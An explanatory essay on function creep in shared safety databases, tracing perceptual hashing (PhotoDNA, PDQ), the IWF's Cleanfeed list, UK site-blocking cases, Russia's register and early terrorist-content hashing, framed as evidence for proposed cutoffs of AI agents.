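# Function creep in shared safety databases: from child-abuse hash lists to terrorist content, and what it suggests for AI agent cutoffs

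## How shared hash lists work, and what function creep means

A shared hash list is a collection of short codes, each computed from an image, video or document that somebody has judged should not circulate. Technology companies check users' uploads against these lists. Once one company has removed a picture, others can find their own copies without anyone sharing the picture itself. The practice began in the 2000s with photographs of child sexual abuse. Companies used the same method for terrorist propaganda in the 2010s, and there has since been pressure to cover more kinds of material.

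Critics call this widening *function creep*, when a system built for one purpose gradually comes to serve others. The worry also applies to a newer idea, in which one decision would lead many independent services to refuse an AI agent (an AI system that browses, buys or runs code on someone's behalf). The case for such a cutoff rests on the danger of mass harm, for instance from a biological weapon. It is hard to know in advance whether its use would stay limited to that danger, and the hash lists are one of the few sources of evidence.

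### Exact copies and near copies

A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short code, and the same file always gives the same code. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, divides these functions into two families in its *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022). Cryptographic hashes, such as MD5 and SHA-256, identify exact copies. If a single bit of the file changes, the new code looks nothing like the old one.

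That works for an investigator checking whether a seized drive holds a particular file, but it works badly on the open internet, where pictures rarely stay intact. Apps shrink, recompress and convert them, and each change gives a picture a completely different cryptographic hash even though it looks the same to a person. Perceptual hashes avoid this problem because they are calculated from the picture as it appears on a screen, as *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), which reports a test for the Australian Federal Police, explains. Similar pictures get similar codes, so software can compare pictures by measuring how far apart their codes are. Somebody has to decide how close two codes must be to count as a match.

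Thorley (2023), in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*, describes the choice between cryptographic and perceptual hashes as a trade-off between precision (how many of the matches are right) and recall (how many of the copies the software finds). Cryptographic hashes have very high precision but low recall. Perceptual hashes are slightly less precise but have much higher recall. Thorley was then director of technology at the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), the industry body that runs the shared database of terrorist-content hashes. The database holds both types.

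### PhotoDNA

The best-known perceptual hash is PhotoDNA, which the computer scientist Hany Farid developed with Microsoft to find child-abuse images. In Farid's published description, which GitHub's *CLI Java wrapper for the PhotoDNA library* reproduces, the software first turns the image grey and shrinks it to 400 by 400 pixels, so that the original size and fine compression noise no longer matter. A high-pass filter then brings out edges and textures, where brightness changes quickly. The software divides the picture into a grid, computes basic statistics for each cell and joins the numbers into a vector. It compares two pictures by computing the Euclidean distance between their vectors, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. A distance below a chosen threshold is a match.

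Microsoft has never published the full PhotoDNA algorithm, and the version outsiders have reconstructed differs in its details. According to Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, the software shrinks the picture to 26 by 26 pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping squares. For each square, it adds up the brightness gradients, with separate totals for rises and falls in the horizontal and vertical directions. Four sums for each of the 36 squares make 144 numbers between 0 and 255, or 1,152 bits in total. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, USENIX Security 2026) gives the same length for a PhotoDNA hash, so the reconstruction probably has the right output format, even if its intermediate steps differ from Microsoft's.

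Steinebach knew of no official threshold for PhotoDNA. Two services could load the same list and still disagree about which uploads match it.

### A worked example with PDQ

PDQ is easier to follow because Facebook published it, announcing the release in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019). GIFCT uses PDQ for still images. An independent reimplementation, pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), describes the steps. The software shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels, makes it grey, and smooths it down to a 64-by-64 grid. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the grid as a sum of wave patterns running from broad to fine. It keeps the strengths of 256 of the broad patterns, finds their median, and produces a 256-bit hash by writing a 1 for each strength above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

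Suppose a list contains the hash of a photograph of a dog, and somebody uploads a smaller copy. The software counts the positions at which the upload's hash differs from the listed one (the Hamming distance). The count might be 6 for the copy and 130 for a stranger's picture of a beach. PDQ's documentation recommends treating 31 or fewer as a match, so only the copy would match.

Dalins and colleagues give the cutoff as 30. The discrepancy hardly matters, for a rather neat reason. The median splits the strengths in half, so a PDQ hash of a reasonably detailed picture has as many ones as zeros, and two codes with the same number of ones always differ in an even number of places. A distance of 31 should almost never occur. (Featureless pictures break the pattern, and the documentation advises throwing away any hash whose quality score is 49 or lower out of 100.)

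If each bit is treated as a coin toss, two unrelated pictures would almost never match by accident. Their codes would disagree at each position with probability ½, giving an expected distance of 256 × ½ = 128 and a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. The threshold is twelve standard deviations below that average, and the chance that a given pair falls within the threshold under this model is around 1 in 10³⁷.

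Real photographs fit the coin-toss model less well at the extremes. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, compared each of a million pictures from the photo site Flickr with 50 others chosen at random, making about 50 million comparisons. In the middle of the range, PDQ distances matched the coin-toss prediction almost exactly, with an average of 128 bits and a standard deviation of 8.2. But if bits were coin tosses, the closest of 50 million pairs should differ in about 84 bits, and the closest pair in the experiment differed in 10, well inside the match threshold. McKeown and Buchanan had removed only files that were identical to the bit, so this pair may have been two shots of the same scene, which the hash is meant to match, but a single extreme value isn't enough to tell.

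Even so, the bits in a list of hashes are unlikely to be perfectly random, because photographs often share features such as sky at the top, a face in the middle or a plain wall behind. Dalins and colleagues averaged each of the 256 bits over several collections of pictures and found that some bits leaned towards 1 or 0 within a collection, most visibly in the police's child-exploitation material. The lean faded when they pooled the collections. Most hash lists cover a single genre, so their bits are less evenly split between 1 and 0 than those from a random sample of the world's photographs.

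Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel show how large the effect can get with other algorithms. Apple's NeuralHash produces 96-bit codes, so in theory someone would have to hash about 2⁴⁸ pictures (some 280 trillion) before two different ones shared a code. With unaltered photographs of faces, it took about 65,000. With PhotoDNA, they found near-matches between different pictures after hashing roughly 25,000 to 130,000 images, depending on the threshold. Hashing *n* images allows about *n*²/2 comparisons, so very roughly one pair in every 300 million to 9 billion is an accidental near-match.

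The error rate usually quoted for PhotoDNA is far more reassuring. Farid (2019), in *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, told a US House committee that the expected rate was about 1 in 50 billion, and the European Commission repeated the figure in 2023. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced it back to Farid and found no explanation of how it was derived. It may have started as a specification. When Fairbrother (2021), in *Safeguarding Podcast*, interviewed Farid, he listed the requirements that the industry had set for any detection tool before PhotoDNA existed, including an error rate of no more than 1 in 50 billion.

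The false-match rate of one in 50 billion could apply to each upload or to each comparison of an upload with a list entry. Farid testified that Facebook received about a billion uploads a day. If the rate applies to each upload, Facebook would see one false match every fifty days. If it applies to each comparison, a list of 100,000 hashes would produce about 2,000 false matches a day. Human reviewers can catch these, but their number would grow in proportion to the list, whatever the added entries depict.

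### The list sets the scope

PDQ converts every photograph into a 256-bit hash in the same way, whatever the photograph shows. Its code doesn't refer to children, terrorism or the law.

Hash matching was designed from the start to rely on human judgement. Farid told Fairbrother that technology companies had spent years trying and failing to build software that could recognise a child, recognise a sexual act and estimate an age. People had already examined millions of abuse images, and the same ones kept reappearing, so Farid proposed software that only checked whether an upload matched an image someone had already judged. The algorithm depends entirely on the list of those images, and Farid called it "useless" without an organisation to supply one.

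The software itself puts almost no limit on what it can be used to find. Whoever can add a hash can make every participating service look for a new file, without any change to the code. In the testimony to Congress, Farid described such algorithms as extracting signatures from "known harmful or illegal content" and did not mention children in that description. Matching is still limited to copies of what is already on the list, so it cannot pick out a new picture on a forbidden subject. The threshold also limits what is matched, and a looser one catches more pictures that merely resemble an entry.

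A company that receives a hash also cannot see what it stands for. GIFCT says its hashes cannot be turned back into the original material. Thorley was more careful and wrote that this cannot *easily* be done. Steinebach mentions experiments that recovered images from PhotoDNA hashes, though it is unclear how much of the detail came from the hashes rather than from the pictures used to train the recovery system. The possibility that images might be recovered is a privacy problem for the people in them, but it does little to help anyone check a list, because even a decent blurred reconstruction would not show who produced a video or why it was listed. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* includes the need to trust databases that "may be difficult to scrutinise" among the method's inherent limitations.

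Keeping a list to its purpose therefore depends on people, who must apply written inclusion criteria and have some way to notice when they stray from them. GIFCT calls its criteria a taxonomy, and its members can label hashes and record disagreement with one another's labels.

### What counts as function creep

The AI Now Institute illustrates function creep with a system that controls workers' access to company grounds, which an employer then uses to track attendance or see who is wearing a face mask. It also notes that the term has no agreed definition. Bert-Jaap Koops, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, set out to define it. In an early abstract, preserved in The Living Library's *The Concept of Function Creep*, he asks why authors call the expansion of a system "function creep" rather than "innovation".

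Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines function creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data ...". The proper activity is what the system is for. The change is transformative because it is a change in kind, but people miss it because it looks like more of the same. It is contestable because it calls for a debate that people have not yet had.

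Under this definition, ordinary growth is not function creep. If a list of child-abuse images grows from ten thousand hashes to a million because investigators have found more such images, the activity has stayed the same. A change in which images qualify is a harder case. Farid told Fairbrother that the first PhotoDNA list held only images of children under 12 in explicit sexual acts, and that moderators had vetted every image three times. If the maintainers of a list like that began to admit pictures of people who might be 17 or might be 19, their job would change from recording obvious cases to estimating ages, which would introduce a new kind of mistake. The size of a list is poor evidence either way, because it could grow by the same amount in both cases.

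An openly decided extension doesn't meet Koops's definition. If the maintainers publish a proposal, hear objections and then vote to include a new category, the change may be transformative, and it may be a bad decision, but it isn't imperceptible. Some cases fall in between. A board might announce a change after making it, or consult the companies that use the list but not the people whose uploads it will catch. An announcement makes the change visible but doesn't give those people a way to object. For hash lists, it therefore helps to adjust Koops's definition slightly, so that it depends more on whether anyone could contest the change than on whether anyone could see it. On that reading, function creep is the gradual use of a system for purposes beyond the one that justified it, without a fresh decision that those affected could contest.

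Koops also observes that "function creep" is pejorative and that people use the term to demand a debate. Some people in that debate favour expansion, including Farid. In the podcast, Farid argued that companies had delayed adopting PhotoDNA because success against child abuse "opens the gate" to demands about terrorism, drugs, weapons and misinformation. Critics of hash lists predict something similar. In congressional testimony, Farid dismissed the slippery-slope objection because societies restrict some speech offline without the predicted dire results. This is a fair reply to the claim that any restriction leads to every restriction, but it doesn't address who decides on the next one.

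### Four ways to widen

People say that a hash list "expanded" when they mean quite different things. A hypothetical charity that campaigns against the ivory trade can illustrate the differences.

The charity downloads PDQ and compiles hashes of photographs from adverts for illegal ivory, which online marketplaces can check against new listings. This is *technique reuse*, which means building a separate list for another harm with the same matching method. No older list has changed, and the charity has to justify the new one and recruit members for it, so Koops's definition barely applies. Thorley wanted hash-sharing standards to work across different harms so that small companies could adopt them more easily. *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (Farid, 2021) includes terrorist material, child abuse, intimate images shared without consent and "dangerous disinformation" among the harms that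 the method might help to contain. Licences once limited reuse somewhat. Dalins and colleagues noted in 2019 that Microsoft's terms largely restricted PhotoDNA to organisations dealing directly with child-exploitation material. PDQ is open source, which removed that obstacle for everyone.

Two years later, the charity lets its members add adverts for antique pianos with ivory keys, which are legal to sell in some countries. The marketplaces now search for these adverts too, although they have installed nothing new and may well not have noticed the change. This is *list expansion*, which means widening what an existing list may contain.

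At first, a match only hides the advert. Later, the marketplaces start closing the seller's account and sending the seller's name to customs. This is *consequence expansion*, attaching new effects to a match. It can happen without any change to the list, so an auditor who checked every entry would find nothing wrong. It also makes errors more harmful, since a false match that used to remove a listing now takes away someone's livelihood or brings a visit from an official. The body that keeps the list may have no say in these effects. GIFCT, for example, leaves its members to decide what to do about a match.

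Finally, a payment company announces that it will drop any marketplace that does not check the list. This is *compulsory adoption*, in which voluntary use becomes a legal duty or a condition of doing business. A marketplace that objects to the pianos can no longer leave. A firm that signed up to hide adverts for poached ivory now reports piano sellers to customs, which it never agreed to do.

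## 2004 to 2014: child-abuse lists and the first uses beyond them

Britain's first widely used list held web addresses, not hashes. In June 2004 BT, the country's largest internet provider, switched on a filter called Cleanfeed, which blocked pages on a list kept by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). The IWF, a British body, had taken reports of child sexual abuse images since 1996. BT acted under intense pressure from children's charities and consulted the Home Office, according to an Observer story quoted in *BT To Block Child Porn Websites* (MarkJ, 2004).

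Pinsent Masons' *BT to block access to child porn sites* explained that the list covered only sites the IWF had judged "illegal to view" in the UK. The rule was narrow, but outsiders couldn't check whether the IWF followed it. Six weeks after the launch, EDRi's *Euro ISPA warns against BT web block-list* (2004) reported that BT had disclosed nothing about the blocked sites or how the filter worked, and that the British and European associations of internet providers were both asking for details.

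Cleanfeed works in two steps. BT's network first checks the IP address of the server that a customer wants to reach. If that server hosts any listed page, the network diverts the request to a second machine, which reads the full web address and blocks only the listed pages. Richard Clayton, a security researcher at Cambridge, published a detailed account of the design in 2005 and later summarised it on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper. Like PDQ, the filter works the same way whatever is on the list.

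BT soon offered Cleanfeed to its competitors on a non-commercial basis (Potter, 2004, *Cleanfeed web blocker offered to other ISPs*). Joining was optional at first. *From child porn to China, in one Cleanfeed* (Edwards, 2006) describes a parliamentary answer in which the Home Office said that every broadband provider was to block the IWF's list by the end of 2007, and strongly hinted at legislation if they didn't. Providers covering 90% of home broadband connections already did so. By February 2009 only about 5% of connections remained outside, and children's charities wanted a law to cover those, according to Index on Censorship's *Who's protecting whom?* (2009). In under five years, one company's experiment had become close to compulsory for all providers, though the list's purpose had not changed.

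### PhotoDNA and its licence

An address list cannot block a copy of the same picture on another site. PhotoDNA can identify such copies. Microsoft Research created it and Farid, then at Dartmouth College, developed it further, according to Microsoft (2009). *Facebook chooses Farid's photo recognition tool* (The Dartmouth, 2011) reported that Microsoft spent millions of dollars on it. In December 2009, Microsoft donated it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of child-abuse material and shares hashes of that material.

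Farid began work because Microsoft wanted to clear the internet of material that was "illegal or inappropriate", in the wording of The Dartmouth's *Research targets child pornography* (2010). The project could have become broader, since "inappropriate" could mean almost anything. The programme NCMEC ran was much narrower. NCMEC's president, Ernie Allen, described its target as "the worst known images of child rape". Microsoft used the software on its own services, Facebook joined in May 2011, and Twitter followed in 2013.

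US law doesn't require these companies to look for abuse images, but a provider that becomes aware of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible. This duty comes from section 2258A of the federal criminal code, which Congress passed in 2008. NCMEC then makes the report available to the police. A company that volunteers to check a hash list must therefore report any match that makes it aware of such material, so police reports were among the consequences for this category from the start.

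Microsoft licensed PhotoDNA to NCMEC specifically for a programme against child-abuse images (INFOdocket, *Facebook begins using Microsoft's PhotoDNA technology*, 2011). Its current product page offers the software free to law enforcement and to firms that make investigative tools, and Dalins and colleagues described similarly restrictive terms in 2019. The limit on PhotoDNA's use came from the contract, since the algorithm itself had none. This was a real obstacle for anyone who wanted to use PhotoDNA on, say, pirated photographs, but Microsoft could relax the terms without asking anyone else, and they did not apply to other people's algorithms.

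### Why this category seemed safe to automate

A hash match shows that a picture is a copy of a listed one, but not who posted it, with what caption or why. This is a serious defect for most kinds of content. A clip of a bombing can be propaganda on one account and news on another, and a film file may be pirated or licensed depending on who has it. But hardly any caption would make it lawful to post a photograph of a child being abused. Most countries ban possessing such images as well as distributing them, so a company rarely needs to know why a user has one.

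The law on child-abuse images is also unusually uniform. Interpol, the international police organisation, keeps a baseline standard for the clearest cases, and according to IWF's *All-time hash data*, material that meets it is illegal in all 196 member countries. Jillian York, a writer on free expression, adds the practical point in Verfassungsblog's *The moderation of extremist content is prone to error, causing real-world harm* (2022) that law enforcement already had a collection of identified images to match against. By contrast, states have no agreed definition of terrorism, and York points out that many have used the word against their opponents.

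These arguments are strong for the core of the category, and the core is large. The IWF, which began hashing images only in 2015, had 3,224,085 hashes on its list at the end of 2025, of which 3,049,074 were of images and 175,011 of videos. Fifty-four member organisations subscribed. Its staff look at every item, and a separate quality team, which answers to a different director, checks their assessments. (What outsiders have been able to check on the IWF and NCMEC lists is a later story.)

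Borderline cases are harder to settle. The list includes 8,988 "prohibited" images, a category in British law for drawings, cartoons and computer-generated pictures. They make up less than 0.3% of the list, but countries differ much more about drawings than about photographs. Age causes more trouble, because the IWF's assessors must be sure that a person is under 18 before they treat an image as criminal, and older teenagers are difficult to judge by eye. In 2025 the assessors examined more than 600,000 images and videos from the British police's national database. The IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* reports that a significant proportion either fell short of the criminal threshold or left doubt about whether they showed a child.

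The best-known hard case involved an image's context, which was not supposed to matter. On 4 December 2008 somebody reported the Wikipedia article on *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the rock band Scorpions whose original cover was a nude photograph of a girl. The IWF judged the picture potentially illegal and listed the page, according to its statement, reproduced in Melon Farmers (2008). Most British providers then blocked the article. Their filters also sent Wikipedia traffic through proxy servers, which made large numbers of British users appear to come from the same few addresses. Wikipedia's administrators could no longer tell vandals from other users, so they stopped unregistered users across most of the UK from editing, according to The Register (2008).

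The IWF removed the page from its list on 9 December. It still thought the image might breach the Protection of Children Act 1978, but cited "the length of time the image has existed and its wide availability" (quoted in ITPro's *IWF does u-turn on Wikipedia 'porn' blacklist*, 2008). Neither reason concerns what the photograph shows. According to Exclaim!'s *UK ban lifted from Virgin Killer Wikipedia page*, the IWF also admitted that its efforts "had the opposite effect", since the block had sent more people looking for the picture. A site less prominent than Wikipedia might have stayed on the list for showing the same cover, because far fewer people would have noticed or complained.

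In October 2025 the IWF began grading some lawful images as "exploitative". The label covers sexualised pictures just short of the criminal threshold, innocent pictures of children who appear in abuse images elsewhere, and pictures of people who are probably but not certainly under 18. In just over two months, staff placed more than 72,000 images in the category, including some that the IWF had earlier assessed as lawful and left alone. The category was internal at first, but the IWF intends to share it with industry and suggests that companies could block the images.

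There are decent reasons for this. A victim may not want any picture from that period of her life in circulation, and abusers do trade the lawful ones. But the argument that the material is illegal everywhere doesn't apply to legal pictures, and how a holiday photograph should be judged depends heavily on context. If the IWF put these hashes on its main list, that would clearly be list expansion. It has at least announced the plan in advance, so critics have a chance to object.

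### Newzbin2

The IWF's address list has stayed with child abuse. The filter that BT built for it did not.

Newzbin was a paid index to Usenet, an old network of discussion boards where people also shared pirated films. In March 2010 the English High Court found that Newzbin had infringed the Hollywood studios' copyrights on a large scale. The site shut down, but a copy called Newzbin2 soon appeared offshore under unknown new owners. The studios could no longer reach the operators, so they asked the court to make BT block the site (Meale, 2011, *NewzBin2*).

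They relied on section 97A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which lets the High Court grant an injunction against a service provider that has "actual knowledge" of someone using its service to infringe copyright. Parliament had added the section in 2003, the year before Cleanfeed began, to comply with a European directive. Nobody had yet used it to make an internet provider block a site.

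Mr Justice Arnold ruled for the studios on 28 July 2011. BT had argued that its customers infringed copyright by using Newzbin2, not by using BT. The judge rejected this, following European case law that treated companies providing only internet access as intermediaries. BT also said that it knew of no particular infringement by any particular person, but he held that it was enough for BT to know that Newzbin2's users infringed on a large scale and that its own subscribers were among them. European rules protected BT from liability as a "mere conduit" but expressly allowed injunctions. They also forbade a general duty to monitor traffic, but he considered an order about one site specific and limited. Any restriction on free expression must be "prescribed by law", and he thought the wording of section 97A made such an order foreseeable enough to meet that requirement.

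BT then argued that the judge should refuse the order even if he had the power to make it. Only about 70% of what Newzbin2 indexed was film and television. The rest mostly belonged to other copyright owners, and the judge saw no harm in protecting them too. Users could get around the block, but he thought it worthwhile even if it stopped only a minority. BT also warned that many similar requests would follow, but he didn't expect that, because applications were expensive and rights-holders would probably save their money for the worst offenders.

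The existence of Cleanfeed made several of these steps easier. In *Ten essential points from Newzbin2* (2011), the internet lawyer Graham Smith noted that the judge distinguished this order from a demand that a provider filter all its traffic, a question then before the EU's highest court. The studios' order was clear and precise, and it only required BT to use a technical solution that it already ran for a different purpose. According to a summary of the case, *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp and Others v British Telecommunications Plc*, BT had proclaimed its ability to prevent other abuse of its systems and "could not now deny it". BT estimated that the block would cost £5,000 to set up and £100 for each later update, so cost was no great obstacle either.

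SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011) prints the final order, under which BT would comply if it used "the system known as Cleanfeed". The order also covered any other address whose sole or predominant purpose was to give access to Newzbin2, once the studios had notified BT of it in writing. The IWF had no part in this. In effect, BT now ran a second list on the same equipment, and the studios, which had a commercial interest, supplied the entries within limits set by a court. In the terms used for the ivory charity, this was technique reuse combined with compulsory adoption, not list expansion, because no copyright site went on the IWF's list.

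Clayton pointed out that blocking a piracy site had the odd side effect of letting researchers examine Cleanfeed. Until then, testing the system had carried a serious risk of breaking the law, because everything it blocked was child-abuse material.

The Independent argued in *Internet providers must not become copyright cops* that BT had reason to be pleased with the ruling despite its defeat, because the decision helped to keep providers from policing copyright on Hollywood's behalf. This view has some merit. The change was far from imperceptible, since a judge had heard BT's objections at length and published 204 paragraphs of reasons.

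### What the existing filter contributed

BT might well have had to block Newzbin2 even if it hadn't built Cleanfeed, judging by what the other large providers did later. All five had some way of blocking the IWF's list by 2014, when Arnold described their systems in the High Court's *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors* (2014).

| Provider | System for the IWF's list | System for copyright orders |
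|---|---|---|
| BT | Cleanfeed, from 2004 | Cleanfeed, later joined by a second system |
| Virgin | Web Blocker, then Web Blocker 2 | Web Blocker 2, after modification |
| TalkTalk | Detica, from 2006 | The system behind its parental controls |
| Sky | Mohawk, from 2006 | Hawkeye, built for these orders in 2011 |
| EE | A separate system | Procera, supplied by BT |

Only BT and Virgin reused their child-abuse filters. Sky spent a six-figure sum on a new system used only to carry out copyright orders. The power to order blocking came from a statute older than any of these filters, and courts could use it even against companies that had to buy new equipment. Cleanfeed mainly made the first case easy to win, because BT could hardly argue that blocking was impossible or ruinously expensive. BT's defeat settled the law for everyone else.

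Parliament had passed separate powers to block piracy sites in the Digital Economy Act 2010. On 3 August 2011, less than a week after the Newzbin2 judgment, the government announced that it would not bring them into force. This decision mattered less than one might expect, because blocking went ahead through the courts.

Smith had warned in 2011 that exceptional remedies can become routine, particularly if internet providers stop contesting them. After Newzbin2, the providers stopped opposing copyright orders and argued only about the wording, so judges granted most of them on written submissions. By October 2014, film studios, record companies and football's Premier League had obtained orders against 41 sites, and applications covering 36 more were waiting. Arnold did not regard this as a flood, and the numbers were small beside the thousands of piracy sites, but the later decisions largely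 lacked the open argument that had made the first one contestable.

Internet providers also made mistakes. In August 2013 BT and Virgin blocked an address that the Premier League had given them, apparently in error, which cut off the website of the *Radio Times*, a television listings magazine, for four days. Sky accidentally blocked the image-sharing site Imgur that December.

### From films to wristwatches

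The Cartier case extended blocking to trade marks. Richemont, the luxury group that owns Cartier, Montblanc and the watchmaker IWC, wanted the five providers to block six websites selling counterfeits. This time the providers fought the request, and they had a better argument than BT had in 2011 because Parliament had never passed an equivalent of section 97A for trade marks.

Arnold found the power in section 37(1) of the Senior Courts Act 1981, which lets the High Court grant an injunction whenever it is "just and convenient". He held that the section was broad enough by itself, and that in any case he should read it in line with a 2004 EU directive, which required injunctions against intermediaries for every kind of intellectual property. He then took the main conditions from the copyright cases, including actual knowledge. Parliament had not made a new decision about trade marks, although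 the government had considered the directive and assumed existing law already complied.

The High Court returned to the child-abuse filters when it considered cost. It noted that the providers already had the necessary technology and had made much of the investment for other reasons, "in particular" to implement the IWF's list or parental controls. This made one more order cheap. By then the copyright orders also supported the case for further blocking, because experience with them helped to show that it was practical and reasonably effective. Richemont's expert had found that UK traffic to blocked video sites fell by 71% while traffic from the rest of the world rose by 28%, though many British users moved to other pirate sites.

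The providers' strongest point was about the number of infringing sites. Richemont had identified some 239,000 potentially infringing sites and confirmed about 46,000, but it couldn't explain why it had picked these six, the most popular of which ranked below five-millionth in the world. Arnold wrote that this caused him "considerable concern", and that the main constraint on trade-mark owners would be the trouble and expense of applying. The expense was a real constraint, since blocking all 46,000 at the film studios' going rate of around £14,000 a site would have cost Richemont about £640 million. Arnold granted the orders "after some hesitation".

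He also added safeguards that the copyright orders had lacked. The page shown to a blocked user had to name the company that obtained the order and explain that the user could ask the court to change it. The orders would lapse after a set period, provisionally two years, unless the providers agreed to continue them or the court renewed them. The Open Rights Group, a campaign group that intervened in the case, had suggested the fuller notice and argued that blocks shouldn't last longer than necessary.

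In *Cartier International AG and others v British Telecommunications Plc and another* (2018), the UK Supreme Court left the blocking order in place but unanimously ruled that rights-holders must pay the providers' reasonable costs of carrying it out. The judges reasoned that an innocent intermediary has no legal responsibility for the wrong and shouldn't pay to put it right. The ruling probably did more to discourage marginal requests than any statement of principle could, because rights-holders now had to pay for the new blocks they requested.

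### Russia's register

Russia went further and faster. In July 2012 President Putin signed Federal Law 139-FZ, which amended a statute on protecting children from harmful information and created a national register of websites for providers to block. The register opened on 1 November 2012. Officials could add child-abuse images, information about drugs and information about suicide without going to court, as well as anything a court had declared illegal to distribute, so from the first day the register's scope went well beyond its public justification. Russian-language Wikipedia had closed for a day that July in protest, warning that the law would lead to wider censorship.

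From August 2013, nine months after the register opened, a separate law allowed blocking over pirated films and television. In November 2014 legislators extended it to music, books and software, with effect from May 2015. From 1 February 2014 another law let the Prosecutor General order the immediate blocking, without a court, of extremist material and calls to join unauthorised protests. The authorities applied that power to political speech within six weeks. On 13 March, days before the disputed referendum in Crimea, they blocked the opposition news sites Grani.ru, Kasparov.ru and EJ.ru, along with the blog of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. In March 2019 new laws extended blocking to "fake news" and disrespect for the state.

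This is weaker evidence than it seems for the slippery slope that critics of hash lists describe. Each category was added by a published law, and several had their own procedures and lists, so dissidents were not quietly added to the original register. Russian courts had also been ordering individual providers to block extremist sites for years before 2012, and a government that wanted to silence its opponents would probably have found a way without a child-protection law. But the law gave a regulator a working list and required every provider to obey it, which made each later category much quicker to enforce.

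### Copyright already had its own matching

The British and Russian cases involved blocking addresses. Copyright owners did not borrow hash matching from child protection, since YouTube introduced the system now called Content ID in October 2007, two years before Microsoft gave PhotoDNA to NCMEC. Copyright owners supply reference copies of their films and music, and the software computes fingerprints from them and compares each new upload with those fingerprints. The owner of a matching work can block the upload, track its audience or collect the advertising money. Earlier in 2007 YouTube had licensed audio fingerprinting from Audible Magic, a company that had been identifying recorded music for years.

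Address blocking is also easier to redirect to other material than hash matching. A court can describe a website in a sentence and order a provider to block it along with any future addresses, as the Newzbin2 order did. Somebody has to obtain each file before it can go on a hash list. Cleanfeed sat between BT's customers and the whole web, whereas a company that checks hashes can examine only what people put on its own service. But a person who met BT's Newzbin2 block could read in the judgment why the site was blocked, while someone whose upload matches a hash usually can't find out who listed the file.

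## 2015 to 2018: a shared database for terrorist content

In 2008 the US senator Joseph Lieberman demanded that YouTube take down hundreds of al-Qaeda training videos. YouTube removed 80 that broke its own rules and left many others up. Danielle Citron (2018), in *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep*, explains that this was a safe choice because the First Amendment makes it very hard for Congress to ban speech for the views it expresses, so Lieberman had little to threaten the company with.

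Islamic State made that position harder to hold. The group and its supporters used social media to recruit and to publicize killings, and governments blamed the platforms when attacks followed. One of the two attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015 had pledged allegiance to the group's leader on Facebook around the time of the attack. *Tech companies move to target terrorist propaganda online* (Abdollah, 2016) reports that Facebook found the post a day later.

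Until then, officials had mostly asked companies to remove particular items. A British police unit got 249,091 pieces of terrorist material taken down this way between 2010 and 2015. Europol, the EU's police agency, set up a similar unit in 2015, and companies removed 91% of what it reported. But each removal took down only one copy, and anyone who had saved the material could upload it again. By October 2016, some EU governments wanted companies to find such material automatically, according to the Council of the European Union's *EU Internet Forum* (2016). A hash list could meet part of this demand by detecting copies of material that had already been identified.

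### Voluntary steps under threat of law

After the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo in January 2015, President Hollande of France called for a law that would make platforms criminally liable for their users' extremist content. On 3 December the European Commission launched the EU Internet Forum, where officials and Europol met Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. The Commission described the approach as voluntary.

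American politicians were also putting pressure on the companies. In the same month, Senators Dianne Feinstein and Richard Burr introduced a bill that would have made companies report any terrorist activity they learned of, much as they already had to report child-abuse material. The bill didn't define "terrorist activity", and critics expected it to produce more reports than the authorities could handle. In January 2016 the White House sent the attorney general and the heads of the FBI and the National Security Agency to Silicon Valley. Fortune (2015) reported that the companies had already begun removing more content, but quietly, because they didn't want to look like the government's police.

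On 31 May 2016 the four companies signed a code of conduct on hate speech with the Commission. They agreed to review reports within 24 hours and remove content that broke their own terms of service. Two digital-rights groups, EDRi and Access Now, had by then left the Forum's discussions because the Commission shut them out of the negotiations. The code covered incitement to hatred and violence against protected groups, not terrorist propaganda as such, but it let the Commission measure how companies handled reports. The Commission's first assessment, in December, found that companies had reviewed only 40% of test reports within a day and removed 28% of the reported material. Věra Jourová, the commissioner responsible, warned that they would have to act quickly to convince her that legislation was unnecessary.

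### Farid's proposal and the companies' reluctance

On 17 June 2016 Hany Farid and the Counter Extremism Project (CEP), a non-profit led by former diplomats and security officials, presented a tool that extended the idea behind PhotoDNA to video and audio. The tool was later named eGLYPH. CEP also proposed a National Office for Reporting Extremism, which would keep a database of extremist material, much like NCMEC's database of child-abuse images. According to Kavanaugh's *The controversial algorithm that could scrub the internet of ISIS propaganda*, CEP's chief executive, Mark Wallace, told reporters that governments would probably help decide what counted as extremist.

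Farid argued, as he had for PhotoDNA, that the same files kept reappearing. He told PRI (2017) that he wanted to keep to the "worst of the worst", such as beheadings and explicit calls to violence, and avoid anything doubtful.

The companies were unenthusiastic. Twitter had already written in February that there was no "magic algorithm" for identifying terrorist content, in a post quoted by the University of Rochester. This was true but only partly relevant, since hashing only finds copies of material someone has already identified. Other objections were better. One industry officer predicted that once governments heard of a central database of terrorist images, "they would all come knocking". Another asked whose definition would apply, and named Saudi Arabia, Russia and China (quoted in Lever, 2016, *Software unveiled to tackle online extremism, violence*).

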